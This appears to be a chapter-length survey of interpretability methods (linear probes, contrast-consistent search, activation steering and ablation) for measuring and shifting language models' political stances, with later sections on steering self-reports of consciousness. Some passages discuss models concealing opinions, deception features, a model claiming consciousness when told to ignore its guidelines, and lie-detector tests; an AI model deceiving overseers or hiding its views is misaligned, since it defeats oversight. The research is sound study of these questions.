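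## Linear probes: reading a political position from activations

A model's description of itself may be a learned reply, and asking for a rating can disturb the state that researchers want to measure. Linear probes avoid both problems because the model doesn't have to report anything. Researchers record its activations while it processes a text, then use a linear formula to estimate a property from them. On political questions, the main difficulty is telling whether the estimated position is the model's, the asker's, or that of the people who usually write such texts.

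### How to build a probe

Researchers start with labelled texts, such as left-wing and right-wing statements about policy. They run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer, often at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations saved for each text form a list *x* of 4,096 numbers. The researchers then look for weights *w*, one per number, such that the weighted sum *w*·*x* separates the two kinds of text. They test the weights on texts they held back, preferably about topics missing from the training set.

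The simplest way to choose the weights is a difference of means:

*w* = (mean of *x* over right-wing texts) − (mean of *x* over left-wing texts)

A new text scores *w*·(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the midpoint between the two means. A positive score puts the text on the right-wing side.

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability:

*P*(right-wing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

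A computer adjusts *w* and the constant *b* to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *n* is the number of texts, *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability for text *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the text is right-wing and 0 if it is left-wing. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training texts.

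The methods can give different weights, as in an invented model with only two activations. Both activations are 2 higher for texts about guns than for texts about taxes from the same side. The left-wing mean is (1, 1) and the right-wing mean is (3, 1), so the difference of means gives *w* = (2, 0). Logistic regression can give weights such as *w* = (2, −2), with *b* = −2.

| Text | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Logistic regression, *P*(right-wing) |
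|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, taxes | (0, 0) | −4 | 12% |
| Left-wing, guns | (2, 2) | 0 | 12% |
| Right-wing, taxes | (2, 0) | 0 | 88% |
| Right-wing, guns | (4, 2) | +4 | 88% |

The difference of means ignores the second number and cannot classify the two middle texts. Logistic regression uses the second number to cancel out the effect of the topic. But suppose that immigration, a topic missing from the training set, raises the first number by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. A left-wing text about immigration then has the activations (2, 0), and the probe classifies it as right-wing. Perfect accuracy on taxes and guns would not reveal this error, so it is important to test the probe on new topics.

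### Ranking politicians

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three small chat models imitate the US president and the members of the 2019–21 Congress, 552 politicians in all. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". Each politician's label was their DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. The scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

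The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of a model's 1,024 attention heads using ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a number instead of a class and penalises large weights. The best probes, mostly on heads in the middle layers, ranked politicians left out of the training data with a correlation of about 0.85 to their actual ranking. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

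A probe could get much of that 0.85 just by recognising each politician's party. If two parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap, a probe that identifies everyone's party but orders the members of each party at random will reach 0.75. The best heads therefore seem to carry some information about differences within a party, but less than a reader might assume from the 0.85.

The models could also have memorised the scores, since the prompts contained little besides a name. To check, Kim and colleagues had the models imitate 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The readings correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes detect something more general than politicians' voting records. Nourji (2026) extended the approach to the European Parliament, and *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) also looks for a partisan direction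 inside a language model.

### Four dimensions instead of one

A single left-right scale can combine positions that don't belong together. France's National Front, for example, is usually described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, therefore built separate probes for four dimensions:

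| Dimension | Left-wing pole | Right-wing pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left-wing and right-wing statements about the events in 970 news headlines. They then compared three ways of finding a political direction in the activations of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first two were the difference of means and logistic regression. The third takes the difference in activations between each left-wing statement and its paired right-wing statement, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component).

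Logistic regression classified 92% to 96% of the test statements correctly, depending on the model. The difference of means classified 64% to 92% correctly and the principal component 50% to 84%, where guessing would give about 50%. These figures are averages over the four dimensions at each model's best layer, so they somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy.

In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the principal-component directions for economic equality and civil authority were closely aligned (similarity 0.85), even though the first is a left-wing pole and the second a right-wing one. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17, so a probe's reading can depend on the layer as well as the text. An ordinary left-right probe did nearly as well as the separate probes on statements like those in the training set. On statements from a political quiz and a media-bias exercise, it lost accuracy while the separate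 probes remained accurate.

GPT-4o wrote all the training statements, so the probes may partly detect its stock phrases for each side, though the quiz results suggest they detect more than that. The labels also don't show what the eight models would say if asked for their opinion, so logistic regression could reach 96% whether a model agreed with the left-wing statements, the right-wing ones or neither.

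### Whose position the probe detects

A probe trained on partisan text may detect only information about what liberals and conservatives tend to write, which a model needs to predict text well. A model could have this information without holding either side's views, just as a political journalist can recognise a conservative argument without being a conservative.

Kim and colleagues had the models write essays on divisive topics without assigning them a side, and took a probe reading at every token. The probe gave a liberal reading to the words "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits". The model was describing other people's arguments, so the probe must have picked up the position under discussion, whether or not the model endorsed it.

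The probe's average readings are also hard to interpret. Across 90 essays per model, they were slightly conservative, between 0.05 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers asked the same models for statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o rated them left of centre on average. The prompts were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But the probe's zero point comes from prompts that name a politician, so it may not mark the political centre in an essay.

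Activations can also hold detailed information about demographic groups. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang studied 22 such groups and found that readings from the activations matched the distribution of people's survey answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. The information appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers trace the gap to the final step, which turns activations into token scores.

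Some of that improvement probably comes from training the probes on survey results, since the model they are compared with answers without seeing any. Training the model further gives it a similar advantage, and Jahanparast and colleagues report that their method was competitive with such training and used nearly 300 times less computation.

Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Reading Between the Tokens* to estimate voting in six national elections. They first trained probes to recognise each party's positions, taken from voting advice applications. They then searched the network for fixed components that point along a probe's direction and make the party's name more likely. They described voters to the model by traits such as age, education and opinions, measured how strongly each description activated those components, and added up the results. The totals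 were often closer to election surveys than the models' answers were, but the improvement varied by country, party and model.

If a probe reads a different political position from a model's activations than the model states in its answers, this is weak evidence that the model is hiding an opinion. The activations may contain an estimate of how retired or university-educated people would answer, and the model may not use this estimate when it answers as the Assistant.

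### How a persona changes the readings

Researchers could try to avoid partisan labels by training a probe on settled facts and applying it to contested claims. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested what happens to such a probe when the model adopts a political character. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and compared the results with those from a helpful-assistant instruction and from no instruction.

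They first measured how the model represents 9,493 common words. They built a direction from "bad" to "good" by averaging the differences in activations across ten pairs of opposites, and built a liberal-conservative direction in the same way. With no instruction, a word's position on one direction was unrelated to its position on the other (*r* = 0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" under the liberal persona (*r* = 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (*r* = 0.79).

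Seven other models changed in similar ways. The changes also resembled the differences between two simpler language models that the researchers had trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. A persona instruction therefore changes how concepts relate to one another in the activations, as well as the model's tone.

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained three kinds of probe for truth and for moral acceptability, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. The truth probes classified 94% to 99% of new uncontroversial statements correctly, and the morality probes about 99% of new actions. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

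On controversial claims, the same probes gave different readings for each persona. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to defend, the median probability of being acceptable was 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and 67% to 97% with the conservative one, depending on the kind of probe.

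Good performance on settled facts therefore does not validate a probe for contested questions. The reading without a persona might still reveal the Assistant's own position, and it fits the model's tendency to endorse liberal positions by default, but it could equally reflect majority opinion. Some of the factual claims, such as those about climate change and fraud in the 2020 election, are also not contested in the sense used here, so a high reading on them may simply be correct.

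### Tying a probe to the model itself

A probe is more likely to reflect the model's own views if its labels come from the model's own answers. Researchers could ask the model for its stance on many policies without describing who is asking, keep the stances that pass a set of consistency tests, and train a probe to predict whether the model agrees or disagrees with each policy.

A probe can predict a model's answers accurately without detecting whether the model agrees with a statement if the model nearly always agrees with one side. Suppose the model agrees with 90 of 100 left-wing statements and 10 of 100 right-wing ones. A probe that detects only whether a statement is left-wing will predict the model's answer correctly 90% of the time. It will be wrong on all 20 statements where the model departs from its usual side, so researchers need to test the probe on those statements.

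In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a model's own choices as labels, though mainly for tasks and not political positions. They repeatedly had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction. They used these choices to calculate a score for how much each model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from activations recorded when the model saw each task alone. This matters because a probe that reads activations during the choice might only detect the letter the model is about to write as its answer.

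The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a topic out of the training set and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. For comparison, they trained another probe on the output of a separate program that represents what a text is about but has no part in the models' choices. This probe predicted the choices less well, especially on new topics, so subject matter alone does not explain the results.

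Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's ratings change when the model's preferences do. For 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, the probe rated the harmless version higher by 4.52 points on average when Gemma had no persona. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe rated the harmful version higher by 1.15 points, while the comparison probe still rated the harmless version higher. The probe trained on Gemma's activations therefore seems to track what the current character prefers, and they found no clear sign of a separate set of preferences shared by all the characters.

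The probe does not carry over to every character. When the researchers trained Qwen further to behave as a sadist, a probe trained on either the default Assistant or the sadist could not predict the other character's preferences. They also found several unrelated directions that predicted choices on familiar kinds of task, so a probe's success does not show that it has found the only place where a model represents its preferences.

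A political version would need to control for the speaker as well as the topic. If a liberal and a conservative ask the same question and the model gives both the same answer, a probe for the model's stance should give the same reading for both. If the reading changes with the asker, the probe may be detecting the asker's politics. Statements the model quotes but rejects would provide a similar check.

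The probe should also work with other wordings and languages without retraining, but researchers have to decide in advance what would count as success. GPT-4o-mini's answers about the Aegean islands favored Greece or Turkey depending on the language, so a probe that reads the model's upcoming answer should give different readings in Greek and Turkish. An internal state that stayed the same in both languages might represent a stable view, but it could equally represent a fixed fact about the dispute, such as which countries are involved. To count as a view, it would also have to help explain why the answers differ.

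### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question.

For each question, the researchers write one version that ends in "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one that ends in "No" (*x*⁻). They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. The probe gives each version a probability *p* of being true, using the same formula as logistic regression. But instead of fitting labels, it minimises the average over all questions of

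[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so it prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a total of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final estimate for "Yes" is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is 0.85 in the first example.

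On ten sets of questions with known answers, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' outputs and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%.

Contested questions raise two difficulties. An undecided model should give 0.5 to both versions, but the second term penalises this and pushes the probe toward one answer. The method also divides questions into two groups without determining which group means "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to do it without labels in principle. Accuracy can't be calculated on a contested question. The probe might separate left-wing from right-wing answers perfectly without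 showing which ones the model accepts.

### Why other features also fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the formula does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Its final estimate is *h*, so it "answers" each question by reporting whether the question has the property.

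The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that any of them can be a linear probe on real activations. The researchers therefore tested this by adding "banana" to half of the question pairs and "shed" to the other half. The method often learned to tell "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false. When the text described somebody else's view, the method could learn to predict that view, especially if the description was prominent.

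This second result matters more for political questions, where a prompt often contains or implies someone's opinion. A party's platform is also consistent under negation, since a party that supports a tax opposes rejecting it. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent other agents' knowledge much as they represent their own, so checking for consistency would not distinguish the two. But they could not demonstrate this for political beliefs, because the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate on statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They suggest several possible causes, including that the model was too weak to detect the pattern.

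Some later papers have tried to repair or check the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, keep the original formula but test whether the probe treats opposite statements as opposites. They used pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups, and added "Yes" and "No" to each.

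One of their measures, the contradiction index, is

*p*(safe, Yes) × *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) × *p*(harmful, No)

The index is high when the probe accepts both a statement and its opposite, or rejects both. If the "Yes" versions score 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If the "Yes" versions score 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" versions 0.15 and 0.12, it is about 0.77. A second measure is how close the score for accepting one statement is to the score for rejecting its opposite. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated the safe and harmful statements well, which suggests that the probes on those models had responded to the meaning of the negation.

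These measures would catch a probe that detects "banana" if the word appears in both statements of a pair, because the probe would accept both and the index would be 1. But if each pair consists of a policy and its opposite, they would miss a probe that detects what a typical progressive accepts. That probe would accept one statement in each pair and reject the other, so its index would be close to 0 whether or not the model shared the progressive's view.

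## Steering: changing activations to test a stance

A linear probe can find a political position in a model's activations even if the model never uses it to answer. Steering tests whether the answer depends on what the probe found.

### Adding and removing a direction

Researchers mainly use two operations. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, and let *w* be a direction of length 1, such as one that points from left-wing texts toward right-wing ones. Addition pushes the activations along the direction:

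*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

A positive α pushes them to the right and a negative α to the left. Ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

If *w* = (1, 0) and *h* = (3, 5), addition with α = 2 gives (5, 5) and ablation gives (0, 5).

Adding a direction to a model's activations may make it oppose a policy it had supported, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide, because a large addition can produce activations that no ordinary text would. If removing a component (ablation) changes the answer, the unmodified model was probably relying on that component, unless the ablation damaged the calculation. If the answer stays the same, either the model didn't need the component or it has the same information elsewhere.

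Any disturbance can change a close decision, so researchers also need to try random directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models toward saying they didn't know the answer to a factual question. The models gave up 18 to 44 percentage points more of the wrong answers they had given inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more of those they had repeated in nearly every run. Steering in random directions, with the same side effects on unrelated text, removed 1 to 9 points of the inconsistent errors. On political questions, a similar comparison might distinguish firm stances from near-ties.

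### Steering along party lines

Wendy Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* applied both operations to Llama 3.1 8B. The direction came from 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at every layer. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance, but from layer 14 onward they separated the parties well. At layer 18 the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.945, meaning a random Republican tweet would score further right than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

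The model's 64.4% is an accuracy and the probe's 0.945 is an AUC, so the gap between them looks larger than it is. If the probe's scores for the two parties formed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.945 would correspond to an accuracy of about 87%. The probe also learned from labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. Even so, the activations seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

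Tam steered the model at layer 18, where the partisan signal was already stable and later layers could still respond to the change. The model completed 150 sentence openings while Tam pushed its activations left or right by 15% to 30% of their length. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described comprehensive insurance for every American after a leftward push and wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. On a $15 minimum wage, it cited a study of benefits to 41 million workers when pushed left and a study of costs to families when pushed right.

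Other completions did not change sides as expected. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. On "packing" the Supreme Court with extra judges, which mostly Democrats have supported, the leftward completion had Barack Obama calling it a "grave threat" to democracy. When pushed right, the model argued that Congress had changed the number of judges before and could lawfully do so again. The model also invented quotations for real politicians, usually from the party it had been pushed toward. Tam trained the probe to recognise who wrote a tweet, so pushing along its direction may change whose voice the model imitates more reliably than which policy it supports.

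Tam also examined the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can recognise. Of the ten features most useful for telling the parties apart, five responded almost only to one party's tweets. One of these responded to voting rights, and another to attacks on the administration over taxes and immigration enforcement. Another of the ten responded to heated language from both parties. The direction therefore mixes party with topic and tone, which may be why it also affected questions unrelated to policy. The model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle as places to move in the United States when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on buying a car or heating a home hardly changed.

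Tam concludes that the model adapts its output to the politics it infers in its user. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the tweets reveal their authors' party and the prompts contained no information about a user. A direct test would tell the model that the asker is a conservative, check whether the activations move along the partisan direction, and then ablate that direction to see whether the asker's politics stop affecting the answer. The paper also gives examples instead of scoring all 150 prompts, and it doesn't compare the partisan direction with random ones. It therefore shows that steering can reverse a stance, but not how often it does or how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

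### Why ablation need not leave a neutral answer

In Tam's examples, ablating partisanship only sometimes left neutral answers, whereas it should do so consistently if partisanship were a layer on top of a neutral core. After ablation, the prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" led to a plain biography, and the minimum wage completion mentioned both benefits and drawbacks. But another completion called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, while repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis". Tam also counts the answer on packing the Supreme Court as left-leaning, although the completion in the paper calls the idea "a disaster for American democracy".

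Tam gives three possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- The model leans left because of its training texts or the people who rated its answers, and this lean is spread across the weights, where removing one direction cannot reach it.
- Partisanship occupies several dimensions, and the ablation removed only one.
- Later layers rebuild the partisan signal from information stored elsewhere.

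A general lean to the left would explain the answer on Obamacare but not the one on Medicare for All. Tam cites as evidence for several dimensions that a simple difference of means reached an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. This is weak evidence, because the difference of means can perform badly even when a single direction separates the two sides perfectly, as in the previous section's invented example of texts about guns and taxes.

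Some evidence suggests that models can recover from an intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that they sometimes corrected themselves, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", while the steering was still active. Llama 3.3 70B did this 3.8% of the time. If a model recovered a political lean after a direction was ablated, but without any such phrase, researchers could easily conclude that the lean had never depended on that direction.

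Ablation could also leave a lean because zero is the wrong target. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that left-wing texts average +1 along *w* and right-wing texts average +3. The midpoint is +2, but ablation sets every text to 0, which is further left than the average left-wing text. The model might then give left-wing answers even if it had no lean before the intervention. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that a model may represent a concept with a constant offset, so that zero does not mean neutral. Researchers can correct for this by moving the component to a chosen value *c* instead:

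*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* − *c*)*w*

With *c* = 2, every text in the example ends up at the midpoint. These figures are not measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. An offset that varied by topic could explain why some of Tam's answers leaned left and others right, but an offset that was the same for every topic couldn't, because it would push all the answers the same way.

Even the corrected version might not reveal the model's own position. The midpoint depends on which texts the researcher collected, and a midpoint between the two parties in Congress could be well to the right of centre in another country. Ablation also gives every text the same value along the direction, so the model loses information it may need to understand political questions.

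### Good directions for reading and for steering

Tam pushed the activations along the probe's own weights, but the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing it. In the guns-and-taxes example, a left-wing text about taxes had the activations (0, 0) and a right-wing one had (2, 0). The difference of means was (2, 0), and adding it to the left-wing text's activations gives exactly those of the right-wing text. Adding the logistic regression weights instead gives (2, −2), which doesn't match any text in the example.

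Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two kinds:

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons, such as topic. When λ is very large, the result is just Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers adjusted the pushes so that they all changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

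The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. On truthfulness, pushing along the best probe changed the answers 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the difference of means. On sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

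Sadeghi and Becker did not test politics, so it is unclear whether the difference of means would have worked better for Tam despite its low AUC. But their results suggest that when steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the same information in another form.

### One direction, several languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used differences of means to test whether a political direction found in English also works in other languages. They took 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and computed a direction for each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B. While the model answered the Political Compass, they changed the output of the 256 heads whose probes best separated the two sides:

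output′ = output + ασ*v*

Here *v* is the head's direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. With α = 25, the model's English scores moved toward the chosen side under all 11 versions of the instructions. The same English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

An α of 25 shifts each head's activation by 25 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, and in some languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the model toward liberal positions in Turkish, the average number of unusable answers to the 62 propositions rose from 0.6 to 32.8. Steering toward conservative positions in Romanian raised the average from 2.9 to 25.6. In English and Slovenian, it stayed below 2. A compass score based on half the propositions is hard to compare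 with one based on all of them.

English steering directions worked in Turkish, so the model does not represent politics in a completely separate way in each language. But it may still take different stances in different languages. Before any steering, all seven models in the study gave significantly different political answers depending on the language.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to remove such differences. They rotated each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible, and then computed a single direction from politically biased answers to neutral ones, averaged over languages. Their method pushes the model toward neutral with a strength that depends on how certain it is:

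γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − *u*), where *u* = −(1/log *K*) Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

*K* is the number of possible outputs and *p*ₖ is the probability of each. The uncertainty *u* is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all outputs are equally likely. With two options, a model split 50–50 gets no push, and one split 90–10 gets 53% of the maximum push. The paper's printed formulas subtract a vector that points toward neutral, which would push the model away from neutral, so one of the signs is presumably a mistake. In two models with 7 billion parameters, steering moved the average stance close to neutral in most languages and sharply reduced the variation between languages.

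Steering a model's answers in different languages toward the same score mostly creates a common view instead of finding one. Suppose a model scores −6 in English, −2 in Urdu and +3 in Punjabi, and a researcher pushes all three scores to 0. The languages now agree on a position the researcher chose, and they would agree whether the model had started with one view, three views or none. The method also pushes hardest where the model is most certain, so it overwrites the answers most likely to reflect a firm view. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry an English-centred bias into the other languages.

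A test of whether a model already holds the same view across languages should not specify which position the answers should reach. Researchers could match the languages using only non-political text, as Sadeghi and Becker did with different models, then change only the part of the activations that identifies the language and see whether the answers converge. If a model's Greek and Turkish answers about the Aegean islands converged on the same position whichever language was the reference, that would be some evidence of a shared view. If they always moved to the reference language's position, the intervention would only have copied one language's answer into the other.

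### Neurons tied to political stance

Training a model to take right-wing positions on one topic often shifts its stance on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six topics, including crime, immigration and science, they trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of a model and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between the two. Neurons with large differences on all six topics, which they called general political neurons, made up about 4.35% of the total. The neurons they classed as topic-specific made up about 0.65%.

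Together these make 5%, which is the selection threshold the researchers had set. We therefore learn little about the models from this total, although the paper presents it as the share of neurons that encode political stance. The overlap is more informative. About 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five. That could reflect a general political stance, or some neurons may change a lot after any additional training. Training pairs of models on a non-political contrast, such as formal and informal writing, would help distinguish these explanations.

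Zhang and colleagues then copied activations from a right-wing version of the model into the same neurons of the original, which mostly leaned left. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all six topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected their own topic. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to be right-wing on one topic. Keeping the general neurons' weights fixed during training reduced the model's average shift on the other topics from 0.63 to 0.42, on a stance scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 20.6% reduction, but it is about a third of the original shift. Fixing the weights of the same number of random neurons didn't reduce the shift.

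These neurons can therefore carry a stance that training has added. The experiments don't show that the original model's left-wing lean is in the same neurons, because the copied activations came from a model trained to be right-wing. The test prompts also told the model to write from "a leaning perspective" without saying which side, so the results only show which side a model picks when told to be partisan. It might take no side if asked a plain question.

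### Steering what a model says about itself

Some researchers have used steering to argue that a model is concealing something. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was conscious in that moment. While it answered, they changed features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to deception and role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed those features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

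If claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying role-play features should have made them more common, but it did not. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. To support this, they tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered 44% truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The same changes had little systematic effect on how it responded to violent, sexual or political requests, which suggests that suppression did not simply undo the model's training in caution.

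But the 44% and 20% do not show that suppression made the model more honest than usual, because amplification could have damaged its answers. A feature also may not do what its label suggests. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing ten deception features in a smaller model removed every deceptive answer in the test. Amplifying them made 21% of the honest answers deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive answers honest. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that models can produce deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that would make it deception.

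Berg and colleagues also found that the model never claimed to be conscious without the instruction to focus on its own focusing, even when they suppressed the deception features. They take this as evidence that suppression alone does not produce such claims. But if suppression makes a model candid and the model privately thinks it is conscious, it should say so after other prompts too. Defenders can reply that the experience exists only during self-reference. The instruction might equally have prompted a meditative style of writing, which the suppressed features would normally have interrupted with a disclaimer.

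Questions with known answers would help to separate honesty from a tendency to agree. If a model with these features suppressed also claimed to have hands, its claim to be conscious would be weak evidence of its actual view. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) included such controls in a different steering experiment. It found that steering made models somewhat more likely to affirm odd claims about themselves, though they accepted plausible claims more readily than impossible ones.

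A model could also describe experiences without either lying or being right. Berg and colleagues accept that it might draw on human descriptions of inner life without representing this as role-play, in which case the role-play features would not activate. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, thinks this is what happens, and traced such statements through the training of much smaller models. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in one large collection of web text, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations used to train a model to act as an assistant. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that trained denials and trained affirmations are equally weak evidence of what a model is like inside. *No Reliable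 Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* instead used classifiers trained on activations to check whether models' answers about their own experience were truthful.

Steering a model's claim about its own consciousness can also change its answers to questions unrelated to the model. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the difference between three small models' activations when they affirmed and when they denied being conscious. Adding this direction raised the models' average rating of their own mind from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10. It also moved their answers on life after death from −0.73 to +0.53, on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes). Šekrst objects that a direction built from two kinds of self-report can show only that the report depends on whatever produces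 it, not that it depends on the state it describes.

The other ratings are a further reason for doubt. After steering, the models rated the minds of chatbots at 6.95, technology at 6.82, natural objects at 6.99 and humans at 7.11. People in the study gave chatbots 2.57 and technology 1.86. On these ratings, steering moved the models further from human opinion and nearly erased the difference between their scores for humans and machines. The paper presents steering as a way to restore human-like beliefs, and many of the survey answers did become more human-like.

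## Tests on models whose belief is already known

Steering can change a model's stance, but nobody can check whether the new answer is closer to the model's own view, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what something is worth to them. One of their checks is criterion validity, which *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes as comparing answers with a measure closer to the truth. No such measure exists for a model's opinion on abortion, but researchers can test their methods on models whose belief they already know, either because it concerns a settled fact or because they planted it. A method that fails these tests deserves little trust on abortion, and success carries over only if an opinion resembles the known belief closely enough.

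### Checking that the test model has the belief

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to say something false, assuming that the models still believe the truth. But a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might say it without drawing on any belief about the sky's color. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

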